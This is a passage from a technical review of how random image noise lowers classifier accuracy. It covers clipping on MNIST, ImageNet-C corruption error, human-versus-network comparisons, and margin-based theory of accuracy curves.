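∫₀^∞ t · (1/(σ√(2π))) exp(−t²/(2σ²)) dt = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

Pixels at full white darken by about 23 grey levels at σ = 0.22. The remaining random variation has a standard deviation of about 0.58σ.

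The brightening can affect a network much more than the random part, because it has the same sign at every background pixel. Suppose one unit adds up 100 background pixels. The sum is 0 on a clean digit. With clipped noise at σ = 0.22, the brightening adds about 8.9 to the sum, while the random parts mostly cancel and add only about ±1.3. Without clipping, the sum would still average 0, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

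The results of Liu and colleagues seem to confirm that brightening alone is harmful. When they added noise with a mean of 25 grey levels, close to the average brightening in the 2020 experiment, and a standard deviation of only 5, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 53.2%. Oddly, noise with a mean and standard deviation of just 1 grey level, which nobody could see, lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points. One possible cause is 8-bit arithmetic, in which a value of −1 can wrap round to 255 and turn a black pixel white. They report only that the noise was converted to whole numbers from 0 to 255, which doesn't settle whether this happened.

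Mu and Gilmer found that brightening did much less harm to their ordinary network, which still scored 97.3% on brightened digits, but a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image scored only 10.4%. Brightening therefore plausibly contributed to the 18% result, but whether it does serious damage depends on the network. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* attributes the result to the uniform backgrounds of MNIST, where even slight changes stand out, which fits the calculation above. The same network was also unusually sensitive to a few artificially bright pixels.

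### Differences between networks

The clearest evidence that the choice of network matters comes from another script, Tamil. *uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, 2026) compared nine networks on 90,950 handwritten characters from 156 classes. The researchers started all nine from weights learned on ImageNet, then trained them on Tamil characters with identical settings and no added noise. Accuracy on clean images ranged only from 95.7% to 97.8%.

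With Gaussian noise of 30 grey levels (σ ≈ 0.12), the same networks differed widely in accuracy. ConvNeXt scored 97.8% and Swin 97.6%, practically the same as without noise. VGG16 scored 96.4%, SqueezeNet 94.9%, GoogLeNet 94.7%, EfficientNet 84.7% and RegNet 68.4%. ShuffleNet fell to 11.2% and MnasNet to 0.7%, about what random guessing among 156 classes would give.

Networks differ widely in how much noise they tolerate. Averaged over all five noise levels, MnasNet scored 0.8%, so it must have scored below 4% even at the weakest level, 10 grey levels. ConvNeXt averaged 97.3%, so it can't have scored much below 95% at the strongest level, σ ≈ 0.24, which is slightly more noise than the 2020 digit network received if 0.05 was a variance. A gap as large as the one between 18% and 96.9% on MNIST can therefore arise without any difference in data or noise.

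Size does not explain the ranking, because SqueezeNet has fewer adjustable weights than MnasNet (0.8 million against 1.1 million) and kept almost all of its accuracy. The experiment doesn't isolate the design feature responsible. Preethi and colleagues added the noise to images of 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarged them to 224 by 224, so the noise reaching the networks was coarser than noise added independently to every input pixel.

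Accuracy also depends on the kind of noise. Ford and colleagues report accuracies from 63.3% to 96.9% for one ordinary MNIST network under four noise distributions. One of their variants keeps only the part of the noise that lies along the 100 directions in which digits vary most, so the noise is still Gaussian but no longer independent between pixels.

### Which digits fail first

In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024), Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues studied which digits a small convolutional network confuses. On clean test images, where it was 98.5% accurate, the network misread 8 most often and 0 least often. It tended to misread 8 as 0, 6 or 9, and 3 as 5 or 7. Its most common single error was reading a 9 as a 7.

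They then damaged the test images in 12 ways, including Gaussian noise, at ten strengths each. The network still tended to read 7 as 2, but reading 9 as 7 no longer stood out. This result is only a rough guide to Gaussian noise because it pools all 12 kinds of damage, including blur, fog and snow. The "likelihoods" also depend on how close the network's output for any image of one digit comes to its typical output for another, not on the number of errors, so a single unusual 7 can determine the figure for the whole class. The researchers tuned the strengths to make accuracy fall in a straight line, so their accuracy curves can't confirm or contradict the S-shape that Levene and Harris found.

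Confusion between similar digits can't account for the most severe failures. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a network that misread every 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 would still be about 50% accurate. A network that is only 18% accurate must also be misreading most of the easy digits.

### Whether MNIST is the least robust data set

Levene and Harris also applied their method to four data sets without images: US cancer death rates by year, flu vaccination rates in 31 countries, and patient records for heart disease and breast cancer. They rank the cancer death data as the most robust of the five data sets and MNIST as the least.

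To make the curves comparable, they remove the limits a and d from each fit, so that every curve runs from 0 to 1. They then calculate the share of the range from σ = 0 to σ = 1 in which each curve lies below the others. This measures how early a curve approaches its own ceiling, however high that ceiling is. At σ = 1, the MNIST curve has risen 94% of the way to its ceiling. The cancer-death curve has risen only 39% of the way, but its ceiling is 242 times the clean error and lies far outside the range they tested.

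The original curves, with noise on all numeric inputs, give quite a different order:

| Data set | Rank in the study | σ at which the bound doubles | Bound at σ = 1 ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 1 | 0.055 | 94 |
| Flu vaccination | 2 | 0.073 | 52 |
| Breast cancer | 3 | 0.303 | 5.2 |
| Heart disease | 4 | Above 1 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 5 | 0.153 | 29 |

By either measure, the supposedly most robust data set is the least robust, and MNIST is in the middle. These ratios also have a weakness, because a very low clean error makes any increase look large. The two regression networks, for cancer deaths and flu, predict a number instead of a class, and their squared errors are in different units from a Brier score. Levene and Harris also tested both networks on the same 31 points they had used for training.

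Only the three classification tasks can reasonably be compared. Among them, MNIST does worst, with a Brier bound of 0.40 at σ = 1, against 0.21 for heart disease and 0.11 for breast cancer. Even this comparison is not entirely fair, because a network that gives every class the same probability scores 0.45 with ten classes but 0.25 with two, so MNIST has more room to get worse. Levene and Harris also add no noise to categorical inputs, which make up 19 of the 28 inputs in the heart-disease data. The ranking of all five data sets reflects the normalisation more than any special weakness of digits.

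### From digits to larger images

Small data sets such as MNIST remain useful for early experiments, which Mu and Gilmer note can be run quickly. Digits work well for checking a specific mechanism, for example by running the same network with and without clipping. The noise level at which accuracy collapses is much less likely than such a mechanism to carry over to photographs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of their benchmark paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that results on damaged images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones, and MNIST images are smaller still.

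Results on digits can overstate or understate how much noise reduces accuracy on photographs. Ink and background differ by nearly the full pixel range, so a digit stays readable at noise levels that would hide the fine texture of fur or feathers. But few photographs have a background of exactly 0, as digit images do, so clipping brightens them much less. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, the CIFAR-10 network kept much more of its accuracy than the digit network at the same noise setting, although the photographs were harder to classify when clean.

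## How accuracy on photographs falls as noise grows

Dodge and Karam (2016) ran an early large test of noise on ordinary photographs in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. They took ten validation images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and added Gaussian noise to every colour value of every pixel. The standard deviation ran from 10 to 100 grey levels in steps of 10, or σ ≈ 0.04 to 0.39. They tested four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: the Caffe Reference Model (a version of AlexNet), VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

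At 90 grey levels (σ ≈ 0.35), the networks' average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still recognise the images easily. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than the other two networks. Dodge and Karam suggest that this may be because they are deeper, with 13 and 21 convolutional layers, while the other two have 5 each. The number of weights doesn't explain the difference, because GoogLeNet has only 7 million and VGG-CNN-S has 102 million. The four networks differ in many other ways, so depth is only a possible explanation.

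In their opening example, VGG-16 labels a Persian cat as a chow-chow once noise is added to the picture. The caption gives the noise as σ² = 50, but 50 is probably the standard deviation. A variance of 50 would mean a standard deviation of only about 7 grey levels, less than the weakest noise in the experiment.

### How ImageNet-C adds noise

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C so that researchers could test different networks on the same damaged photographs. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation images at five severities, making 75 versions of the set. For Gaussian noise, it scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, adds the noise, clips the result and rounds it to 8 bits. It stores every damaged picture as a lightly compressed JPEG. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) used their own code for the same scaling, noise, clipping and rounding steps, and got the same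 results as on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image edition of the benchmark.

The table lists the five severities. The displacement is for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, and ignores clipping. The last column gives the share of noise draws that would push a mid-grey pixel past black or white.

| Severity | σ | Grey levels (of 255) | Typical displacement | Mid-grey values clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
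| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 31 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 47 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 70 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 101 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 147 | 19% |

Each step in severity raises σ by about half, which roughly doubles the variance. Even severity 1 is stronger than the raw noise of Azzari and colleagues' phone sensor at ISO 1250, where σ stayed below 0.07 at every brightness. A score averaged over the five severities therefore mostly reflects performance under much stronger noise than a properly working camera produces in reasonable light.

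Clipping makes the top severities somewhat milder than labelled. At a nominal σ of 0.38, the noise left on a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The JPEG step seems to matter much less. Dodge and Karam saw no significant loss of accuracy on clean photographs until the JPEG quality setting fell below 20 out of 100. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, saved noisy photographs as both JPEGs and lossless PNGs and found no noteworthy difference in the networks' results. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) used a measure of visible quality to compare the benchmark's noisy images with freshly made ones, and the five σ values matched.

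### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich don't score networks by plain accuracy, because some kinds of damage are harder than others. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They divide each network's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same images. Let E_s be the share of images a network mislabels at severity s. Its corruption error for one kind of damage is

CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet).

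AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images, E_clean, so it compares the number of points lost:

relative CE = 100 × Σ(E_s − E_clean) ÷ Σ(E_s − E_clean for AlexNet).

The published scores for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, show how the two measures work. AlexNet mislabelled 88.6% of the images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities; *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives the figure to more decimals, 88.6428%. ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 80, so its average error was 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9%. On clean images, AlexNet mislabelled 43.5% and ResNet-50 23.9%. The relative corruption error of ResNet-50 is therefore

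100 × (70.9 − 23.9) ÷ (88.6 − 43.5) = 100 × 47.0 ÷ 45.1 ≈ 104,

which agrees with the published value.

These averages also limit how high the accuracy can have been at each σ. ResNet-50 was 29.1% accurate on average, so its five accuracies add up to about 145 points. If accuracy never rises as the noise gets stronger, the accuracy at severity 3 is no higher than at severities 1 and 2, so it cannot exceed a third of the total, or about 48%. The same argument gives a ceiling at every severity, which at severity 1 is the clean accuracy.

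| σ | AlexNet, at most | ResNet-50, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| 0.12 | 28% | 73% |
| 0.18 | 19% | 48% |
| 0.26 | 14% | 36% |
| 0.38 | 11% | 29% |

AlexNet had lost about half or more of its clean accuracy by σ = 0.12. ResNet-50 may have lost little accuracy at that noise level, but it had lost at least 27 points by σ = 0.18.

### Did robustness improve between 2012 and 2019?

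ResNet-50 did better than AlexNet on Gaussian noise, with a corruption error of 80 against 100. Its average corruption error over all 15 kinds of damage was 76.7. But its average relative corruption error was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the better scores came mostly from better accuracy on clean images.

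ResNet-50 was 19.6 points more accurate than AlexNet on clean images and 17.7 points more accurate on noisy ones. It made fewer mistakes under noise because its clean accuracy was higher, even though it lost about two points more than AlexNet did. The next table shows the same calculation for all seven networks in the main comparison. Accuracy under noise is the average over the five severities, and the last column divides it by the clean accuracy.

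| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 11% | 45 | 20% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 5% | 53 | 9% |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 14% | 55 | 20% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 21% | 51 | 29% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 27% | 47 | 37% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 23% | 47 | 33% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 29% | 47 | 38% |

Measuring robustness by percentage points lost makes accurate networks look less robust. ResNet-50 lost about 47 of its 76.1 points of clean accuracy (62%), while AlexNet lost about 45 of its 56.5 (80%). With enough noise, every network's accuracy falls to about 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Each network has then lost nearly all its clean accuracy, so the one that was most accurate on clean images appears the least robust. Several of ImageNet-C's severities are strong enough for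 this to distort the comparison, at least for AlexNet, whose accuracy was already at most 19% at severity 3.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 allow a fairer comparison because their accuracy on clean images differs by less than a point. Under noise, ResNet-18 was about 9 points more accurate. So ResNet-18 was somewhat more robust than VGG-11, even though its relative corruption error is no better than AlexNet's.

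SqueezeNet did worst of the seven, although it beat AlexNet on clean images. The same design kept almost all its accuracy at σ ≈ 0.12 in Preethi and colleagues' experiment on Tamil handwriting. A network's tolerance of noise on handwriting is evidently a poor guide to its tolerance on photographs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested classifiers with much fainter noise. Their companion collection, ImageNet-P, contains sets of nearly identical pictures, and the score is the share of slightly noisy copies that a classifier labels differently from the clean original. The share was 23.7% for AlexNet, about 14% for ResNet-50 and about 35% for SqueezeNet. ResNet-50 was therefore considerably steadier than AlexNet where the noise was too weak for floor effects to matter. These figures don't measure lost accuracy, because a change from one wrong label to another also counts.

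Some networks of the same period lost fewer points than AlexNet even by the stricter measure. ResNeXt-50, which splits each layer of a ResNet into parallel branches, was only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images. But its relative corruption error, averaged over all 15 kinds of damage, was 88.6, against 105.0 for ResNet-50 and 80.1 for the larger ResNeXt-101. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones in its block, did better on noise than ResNets, as did networks that process the picture at several scales at once.

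### Networks trained on pictures from the web

Later networks differ from ResNet-50 in design and training data. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other. CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures. Multimodal language models connect an image encoder of this kind to a language model, which answers questions about the picture.

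Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models in *LAION-C*, including vision transformers, ConvNeXts and older convolutional networks. The newer models had reached a plateau on ImageNet-C, with average accuracy close to or above 60%. ResNet-50's scores from 2019 average about 39% across all 15 kinds of damage. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones for at least part of their comparison, which makes every picture easier to label.

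Li and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect robustness at all. ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on types of damage absent from their training data, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on any of them. But web collections such as LAION-400M already contain noisy and blurred photographs, and Li and colleagues found examples by searching for the names of the damage types. Noise is therefore no longer much of a distribution shift for a model trained on LAION. Li and colleagues also used FID, a standard distance between two sets of images based on a network's internal features, to compare the collections. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own new test set.

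A model may cope with noise because it saw plenty of it in training. This matters for the scientific question of how well networks generalise, but less for someone whose camera produces ordinary noise, since the model still copes with that noise. The same model may fail on a sensor fault that hardly ever appears in web pictures, and a good score on Gaussian noise would not show this.

The Tamil handwriting experiment gives the clearest sign that some newer designs lose fewer points to noise, because its networks all had similar accuracy on clean images. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer Swin held up best. All the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so exposure to web pictures can't fully explain the difference. But handwriting is much easier to classify than photographs, and the SqueezeNet result shows that accuracy under noise can differ greatly between the two.

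Multimodal models are harder to compare with ordinary classifiers, because researchers mostly test them on questions instead of labels. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gives results for LLaVA, an open model, using SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, as the image encoder. With noise at severity 3, the model scored 73.3 on VQAv2 and 59.5 on GQA, which are sets of questions about photographs, and 83.8 on POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in the picture. Scores on all three were 1.7 to 3.5 points lower with blur at the same severity, and 1.2 to 1.4 points higher with "digital" damage, the group that includes JPEG compression.

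*What do your logits know?* (2026) found the opposite order, with Gaussian noise doing more harm overall than glass blur or motion blur. It used questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple solid shapes. The two results needn't conflict, because no natural scale matches a given σ with a given amount of blur. Which one looks worse therefore depends on the strengths the experimenters chose.

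*Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (2025) reports that models with high captioning scores on clean pictures do not necessarily keep those scores on noisy ones. A buyer choosing between two models for a noisy camera would therefore need to test both on noisy pictures.

Some newer models lose fewer points of accuracy to noise than older ones, while others only start higher. ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet by about as much on noisy images as on clean ones, so it lost about as many points to noise. ResNeXt and DenseNet lost fewer. Models trained on web pictures probably do too, though part of their advantage likely comes from noisy pictures in their training data.

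### People against networks

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 online workers to sort photographs into ten breeds of dog. The noise had a standard deviation of 40 to 200 grey levels (σ ≈ 0.16 to 0.78). Dodge and Karam went as high as 200 because people still did well at 100 in a preliminary test. The workers first looked through 250 clean examples and could consult them again while answering. Excluding one worker who scored 8%, they averaged 92.9% on clean photographs.

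The networks VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 were about as accurate as people on clean pictures but much less accurate on noisy ones. Further training on noisy pictures helped, but people stayed well ahead. Noise hurt the networks more than blur did, while people had more trouble with blur.

Using only 25 photographs per breed for the further training may have widened the gap between people and networks. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on a far larger number of noisy pictures, and those networks beat people on the kind of noise they had trained on. The testing order may also have favoured people. Each picture appeared first with the strongest noise. After a correct answer, Dodge and Karam counted the weaker levels as correct too, and after a wrong one, they showed the picture again later with less noise. Someone guessing at random would get credit for 10% of pictures at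 the strongest level but for 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% at the weakest. The networks went through the same procedure, but a network that gives the same breed every time gains nothing from extra attempts. The networks without further training put most very noisy pictures into one or two breeds.

A laboratory experiment avoids both problems. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed people each picture for 0.2 seconds, then immediately showed a patterned mask to limit how long the brain could keep processing the image. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. Random guessing would score 6.25%. Five students, including one author of the study, each judged 1,280 pictures, 160 at each noise level. No one saw the same picture twice. The networks chose among the same 16 categories.

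The experimenters turned each photograph grey, reduced its contrast to 30%, and then added uniform rather than Gaussian noise. Every pixel received a random value between −w and w, with all values equally likely. At w = 0.1, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058. Because the differences between light and dark areas are only 30% of their original size, the noise is as strong relative to the picture as noise with σ ≈ 0.19 would be at full contrast, which is close to severity 3 of ImageNet-C.

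| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at w = 0.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

VGG-16 was 9 points more accurate than people on images without noise, but 31 points less accurate on noisy ones. Its accuracy fell by 46 points, while that of people, who had a fifth of a second to look, fell by 5, so lost information cannot account for the network's drop. The low contrast may have made the images harder for networks trained on normal photographs, but the contrast was the same with and without noise.

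VGG-16 also lost fewer points than AlexNet in this experiment, whereas VGG-11 and VGG-19 both lost more than AlexNet on ImageNet-C. The two tests differ in several ways, but the floor effect would produce this pattern. With 16 classes and moderate noise, AlexNet's accuracy could still fall further, but on ImageNet-C it was already almost as low as it could go.

The longer study of 2018 replaced AlexNet and VGG-16 with ResNet-152 and VGG-19, tested twelve kinds of image change and collected 82,880 human answers. People were again clearly better than the networks with uniform noise. They were also better with most of the other changes, but about equal to the networks when only the colour changed.

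### The default answer under strong noise

Under very strong noise, networks favour one category rather than guessing at random. In the 2017 experiment, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled nearly every picture "bottle" once w reached 0.6, and in 2018 ResNet-152 did much the same. People spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, even on pictures they could hardly make out. The category a network favoured was not simply the most common class in its training data, and it changed with the kind of damage. Geirhos and colleagues also found that the networks' confidence in their answers rose again at some of the highest noise levels.

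The multimodal models in *What do your logits know?* similarly changed more of their answers from "Yes" to "No" as the noise grew, which drove accuracy towards zero. Random guessing would have been right about half the time. Accuracy could approach zero this way only if "Yes" was the correct answer to nearly all of the questions.

Under heavy noise, measured accuracy depends on the mix of test pictures as well as on the network. A network that answers "bottle" for every heavily noised picture scores 6.25% on a balanced test with 16 classes, but it would score 60% in a bottling plant where 60% of the pictures show bottles. Its accuracy curve would level off at 60% and look reassuring, even though the network was ignoring the pictures.

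### Newer comparisons with people

More recent models have caught up with people on other kinds of damage. Li and colleagues designed six artificial kinds that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with geometric shapes, or changing its brightness in a chequerboard pattern. They collected 11,400 answers from 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes. The best models matched or beat the best of the students, but two multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, still had difficulty classifying the pictures.

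None of the six kinds of damage is Gaussian noise, so this reversal is only indirect evidence about noisy cameras. It is still fairly strong, because the students had more than ten times as long to look as those in the earlier laboratory experiments, and the models had less chance to be trained on such damage than on noise. The best current models probably lose less than the 46 points that VGG-16 lost, but the smaller networks that run inside cheap cameras may well lose about that much.

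Even if people and networks were equally accurate, they could fail on different pictures. In 2017, Dodge and Karam found little correlation between human and network errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) revisits the question with a larger collection of human answers to distorted pictures. It measures the strength of each distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy, so that noise, blur and other damage can be compared on one scale. Vision-language models agreed with people most consistently. Vision transformers resembled people more than convolutional networks did when the distortion was mild, and less when it was severe.

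## Why the distance to the decision boundary sets the curve

As noise increases, accuracy on both digits and photographs falls slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Much of this shape follows from each image's margin, the straight-line distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary. The calculation is simplest for a linear classifier with two classes, because its decision boundary is flat.

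### One image and a flat boundary

Take a correctly labelled image with margin d, and let u be the direction of length 1 that runs from the image straight to the boundary. Noise ε moves the image in all n dimensions, but only the part along u brings it closer to the boundary. That part is the weighted sum

u·ε = u₁ε₁ + u₂ε₂ + … + uₙεₙ.

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian. Its mean here is zero, and its variance is σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²) = σ², because u has length 1. The label changes when this sum exceeds d, so

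probability of error = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below t. The error rate is 2.3% when σ is half the margin, 15.9% when σ equals the margin, and 30.9% when σ is twice the margin.

The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. Noise of a given σ moves a large image much farther than a small one, but almost all the extra movement is parallel to the boundary. Ford and colleagues illustrate this by solving the formula for the margin, d = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate). If a linear classifier has a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 away. Typical noise at that σ moves a CIFAR-10 image by 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the boundary, yet 99% of noisy copies keep their label.

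The margin depends on the classifier as well as the image. In the earlier example of plain grey pictures, the classifier that reads only the top-left pixel has a margin of 0.1, while one that averages all 784 pixels has a margin of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Noise with σ = 0.1 therefore lowers the accuracy of only the first.

The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, point out that u·ε is a sum of many small independent terms, so the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian even if each pixel's noise is not. Uniform noise and Gaussian noise with the same variance should therefore reduce accuracy by about the same amount. The argument fails for a classifier that relies on only a few pixels.

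### From margins to an accuracy curve

A test set contains images with many different margins, and its accuracy curve is the average of their individual curves. Suppose a two-class test set has three groups of images of equal size, with margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

| σ | Variance | Accuracy, margin 0.2 | Accuracy, margin 0.5 | Accuracy, margin 1.0 | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 97.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
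| 0.2 | 0.04 | 84.1% | 99.4% | 100% | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 65.5% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 57.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 70.4% |

The curve starts flat because even the nearest boundary is many standard deviations away. At σ = 0.05, an image with a margin of 0.2 is four standard deviations from the boundary, and the classifier mislabels about 3 in 100,000 of its noisy copies. Each group's accuracy falls fastest at σ = d/√2, about 0.7 times its margin d. The combined curve is steepest near σ = 0.15, where the group with the smallest margin is losing accuracy fastest. It flattens at higher σ because that group's accuracy is already close to 50%.

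Images with small margins cause most of the early losses in accuracy. At σ = 0.2, 96% of all errors come from the group with a margin of 0.2. The average margin is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy. If every image had the average margin of 0.57, accuracy at σ = 0.2 would be 99.8% instead of 94.5%.

A purely linear classifier produces this S-shape. The similar curve that Levene and Harris fitted with a Gompertz function is therefore not, by itself, evidence for their suggestion that errors compound inside the network.

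When plotted against variance instead of σ, the same accuracies seem to drop almost at once and then tail off slowly. This is because the flat start, up to σ = 0.1, takes up a tenth of a σ axis that runs from 0 to 1, but only a hundredth of a variance axis of the same range. Accuracy falls by 47 points per unit of σ between σ = 0.1 and 0.2, and by 24 points between 0.5 and 1, about half as fast. Per unit of variance, the rates over the same intervals are 158 and 16 points, a tenfold difference. When a published curve shows an early collapse, it helps to check which quantity is on the horizontal axis.

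No image in this example has a margin below 0.2, but real test sets include images next to a boundary. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves that, for weak noise in a network's internal features, the share of inputs whose label changes is proportional to the noise's standard deviation, σ, times the density of inputs at the boundary. If p is the density of images at distance zero on each side, the share is about 2pσ/√(2π), or 0.8pσ.

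Noise corrects some predictions by pushing misclassified images across the decision boundary. If correct and wrong predictions are equally common right beside the boundary, these gains nearly cancel the losses from correctly classified images that cross it. Accuracy therefore barely changes at low noise levels, even though predicted labels are already changing.

Han and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 pictures a network mislabels most readily under noise tend to have neutral colours and an object that resembles its background, while the most stable ones are bright, with strong contrast. The network was much more stable on frogs than on airplanes. Its confidence on the clean picture was a poor estimate of how often it would keep the same label under noise. That confidence is a single number for each picture, while the chance of keeping the label falls as σ rises.

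### Random noise and worst-case changes

The distance to the boundary also links random noise to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image chosen to make a classifier fail. The shortest such change runs along u and has length d. The squares of a random unit vector's n components add up to 1, so its component along u is typically only about 1/√n. An image therefore has to travel about d√n in a random direction to get a distance d closer to the boundary.

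Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for linear classifiers and extended it to classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 388. A classifier can therefore stay accurate under plainly visible random noise even when an adversary could move the picture across the decision boundary with a change hundreds of times smaller.

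Fawzi and colleagues also covered cases in between, where an adversary can choose the best change but only within m random directions. The shortest successful change is then about d√(n/m) long. They tested this prediction on 1,000 images for each of four networks, one trained on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. With m set to a hundredth of n, the measured length averaged 1.05 times the prediction on MNIST, 1.10 on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 for both ImageNet networks. This ratio varied more between images on MNIST, where its standard deviation was 0.34, than on ImageNet, where it was less than 0.1.

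This evidence is strong for groups of directions but less direct for a single direction, because even 1% of an ImageNet image's dimensions is about 1,500 directions. A single random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary, so the distance to the boundary varies widely from one random direction to another, even for a linear classifier.

### Correlated noise

When the errors in different pixels are correlated, a covariance matrix Σ describes the noise. Its diagonal holds the variance of each pixel, and its other entries show how pairs of pixels vary together. The noise along u then has variance uᵀΣu instead of σ², and the error rate for a flat boundary becomes

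Φ(−d/√(uᵀΣu)).

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, fix the total variance of the noise, summed over all pixels, and derive how far the noise must be scaled up to change a given share of labels. Up to constants that depend on that share, the required scale is d/√(uᵀΣu), where d is the distance to the decision boundary, Σ is the covariance of the noise before scaling, and u is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. They prove this for linear classifiers and for classifiers whose boundary lies between two nearby parallel planes in the region that the noise reaches. At equal total variance, noise changes more labels when more of it lies along u.

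Noise with the same total variance can produce very different error rates, depending on how the variance is distributed across directions. In the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.23, noise with σ = 0.1 has a total variance of 30.7. If the noise is independent between pixels, the error rate is 1%. If the same variance is spread evenly over only 100 directions that include u, the error rate is 34%. It is 48% if all the variance is along u, and zero if none is.

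Correlated noise can be more or less harmful than independent noise, depending on the classifier. If the direction u has no particular relation to the noise, uᵀΣu is about the same for both. In banding, all pixels in a row share one error. Suppose that the rows are 32 pixels long and that the error has the same variance at each pixel as independent noise. If the classifier adds up the pixels of a row with equal weights, the noise along u is √32 ≈ 5.7 times as strong as independent noise. If it subtracts neighbouring pixels in the row from each other, the shared error cancels.

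Franceschi and colleagues tested noise that depends on the picture by adding it only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same total variance in each. For most photographs, the VGG-19 network tolerated noise whose length was between √n/2 and 2√n times the margin, as predicted for a u with no special relation to the noise. It tolerated more on some pictures with many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues note that white pixels are often background, which violates the assumption of no special relation. A classifier that gives background pixels little weight would tolerate noise there unusually well.

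One result on MNIST doesn't fit a flat boundary. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network misclassified 3.1% of images with independent noise at σ = 0.3, but 36.7% when they kept only the part of the noise along the 100 directions in which digits vary most. Dropping part of the noise can't increase the noise along any direction. With flat boundaries between the ten digits, each of the nine wrong digits could therefore still account for at most 3.1%, and the total error rate could be at most 28%. Either Ford and colleagues strengthened the noise after removing part of it, or flat boundaries describe this network badly.

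### Tests on trained networks

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how closely the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, it would be 2.33σ away. They compared this distance with the distance to the nearest mislabelled image they could find using projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. The networks included ordinary ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, others trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial perturbations.

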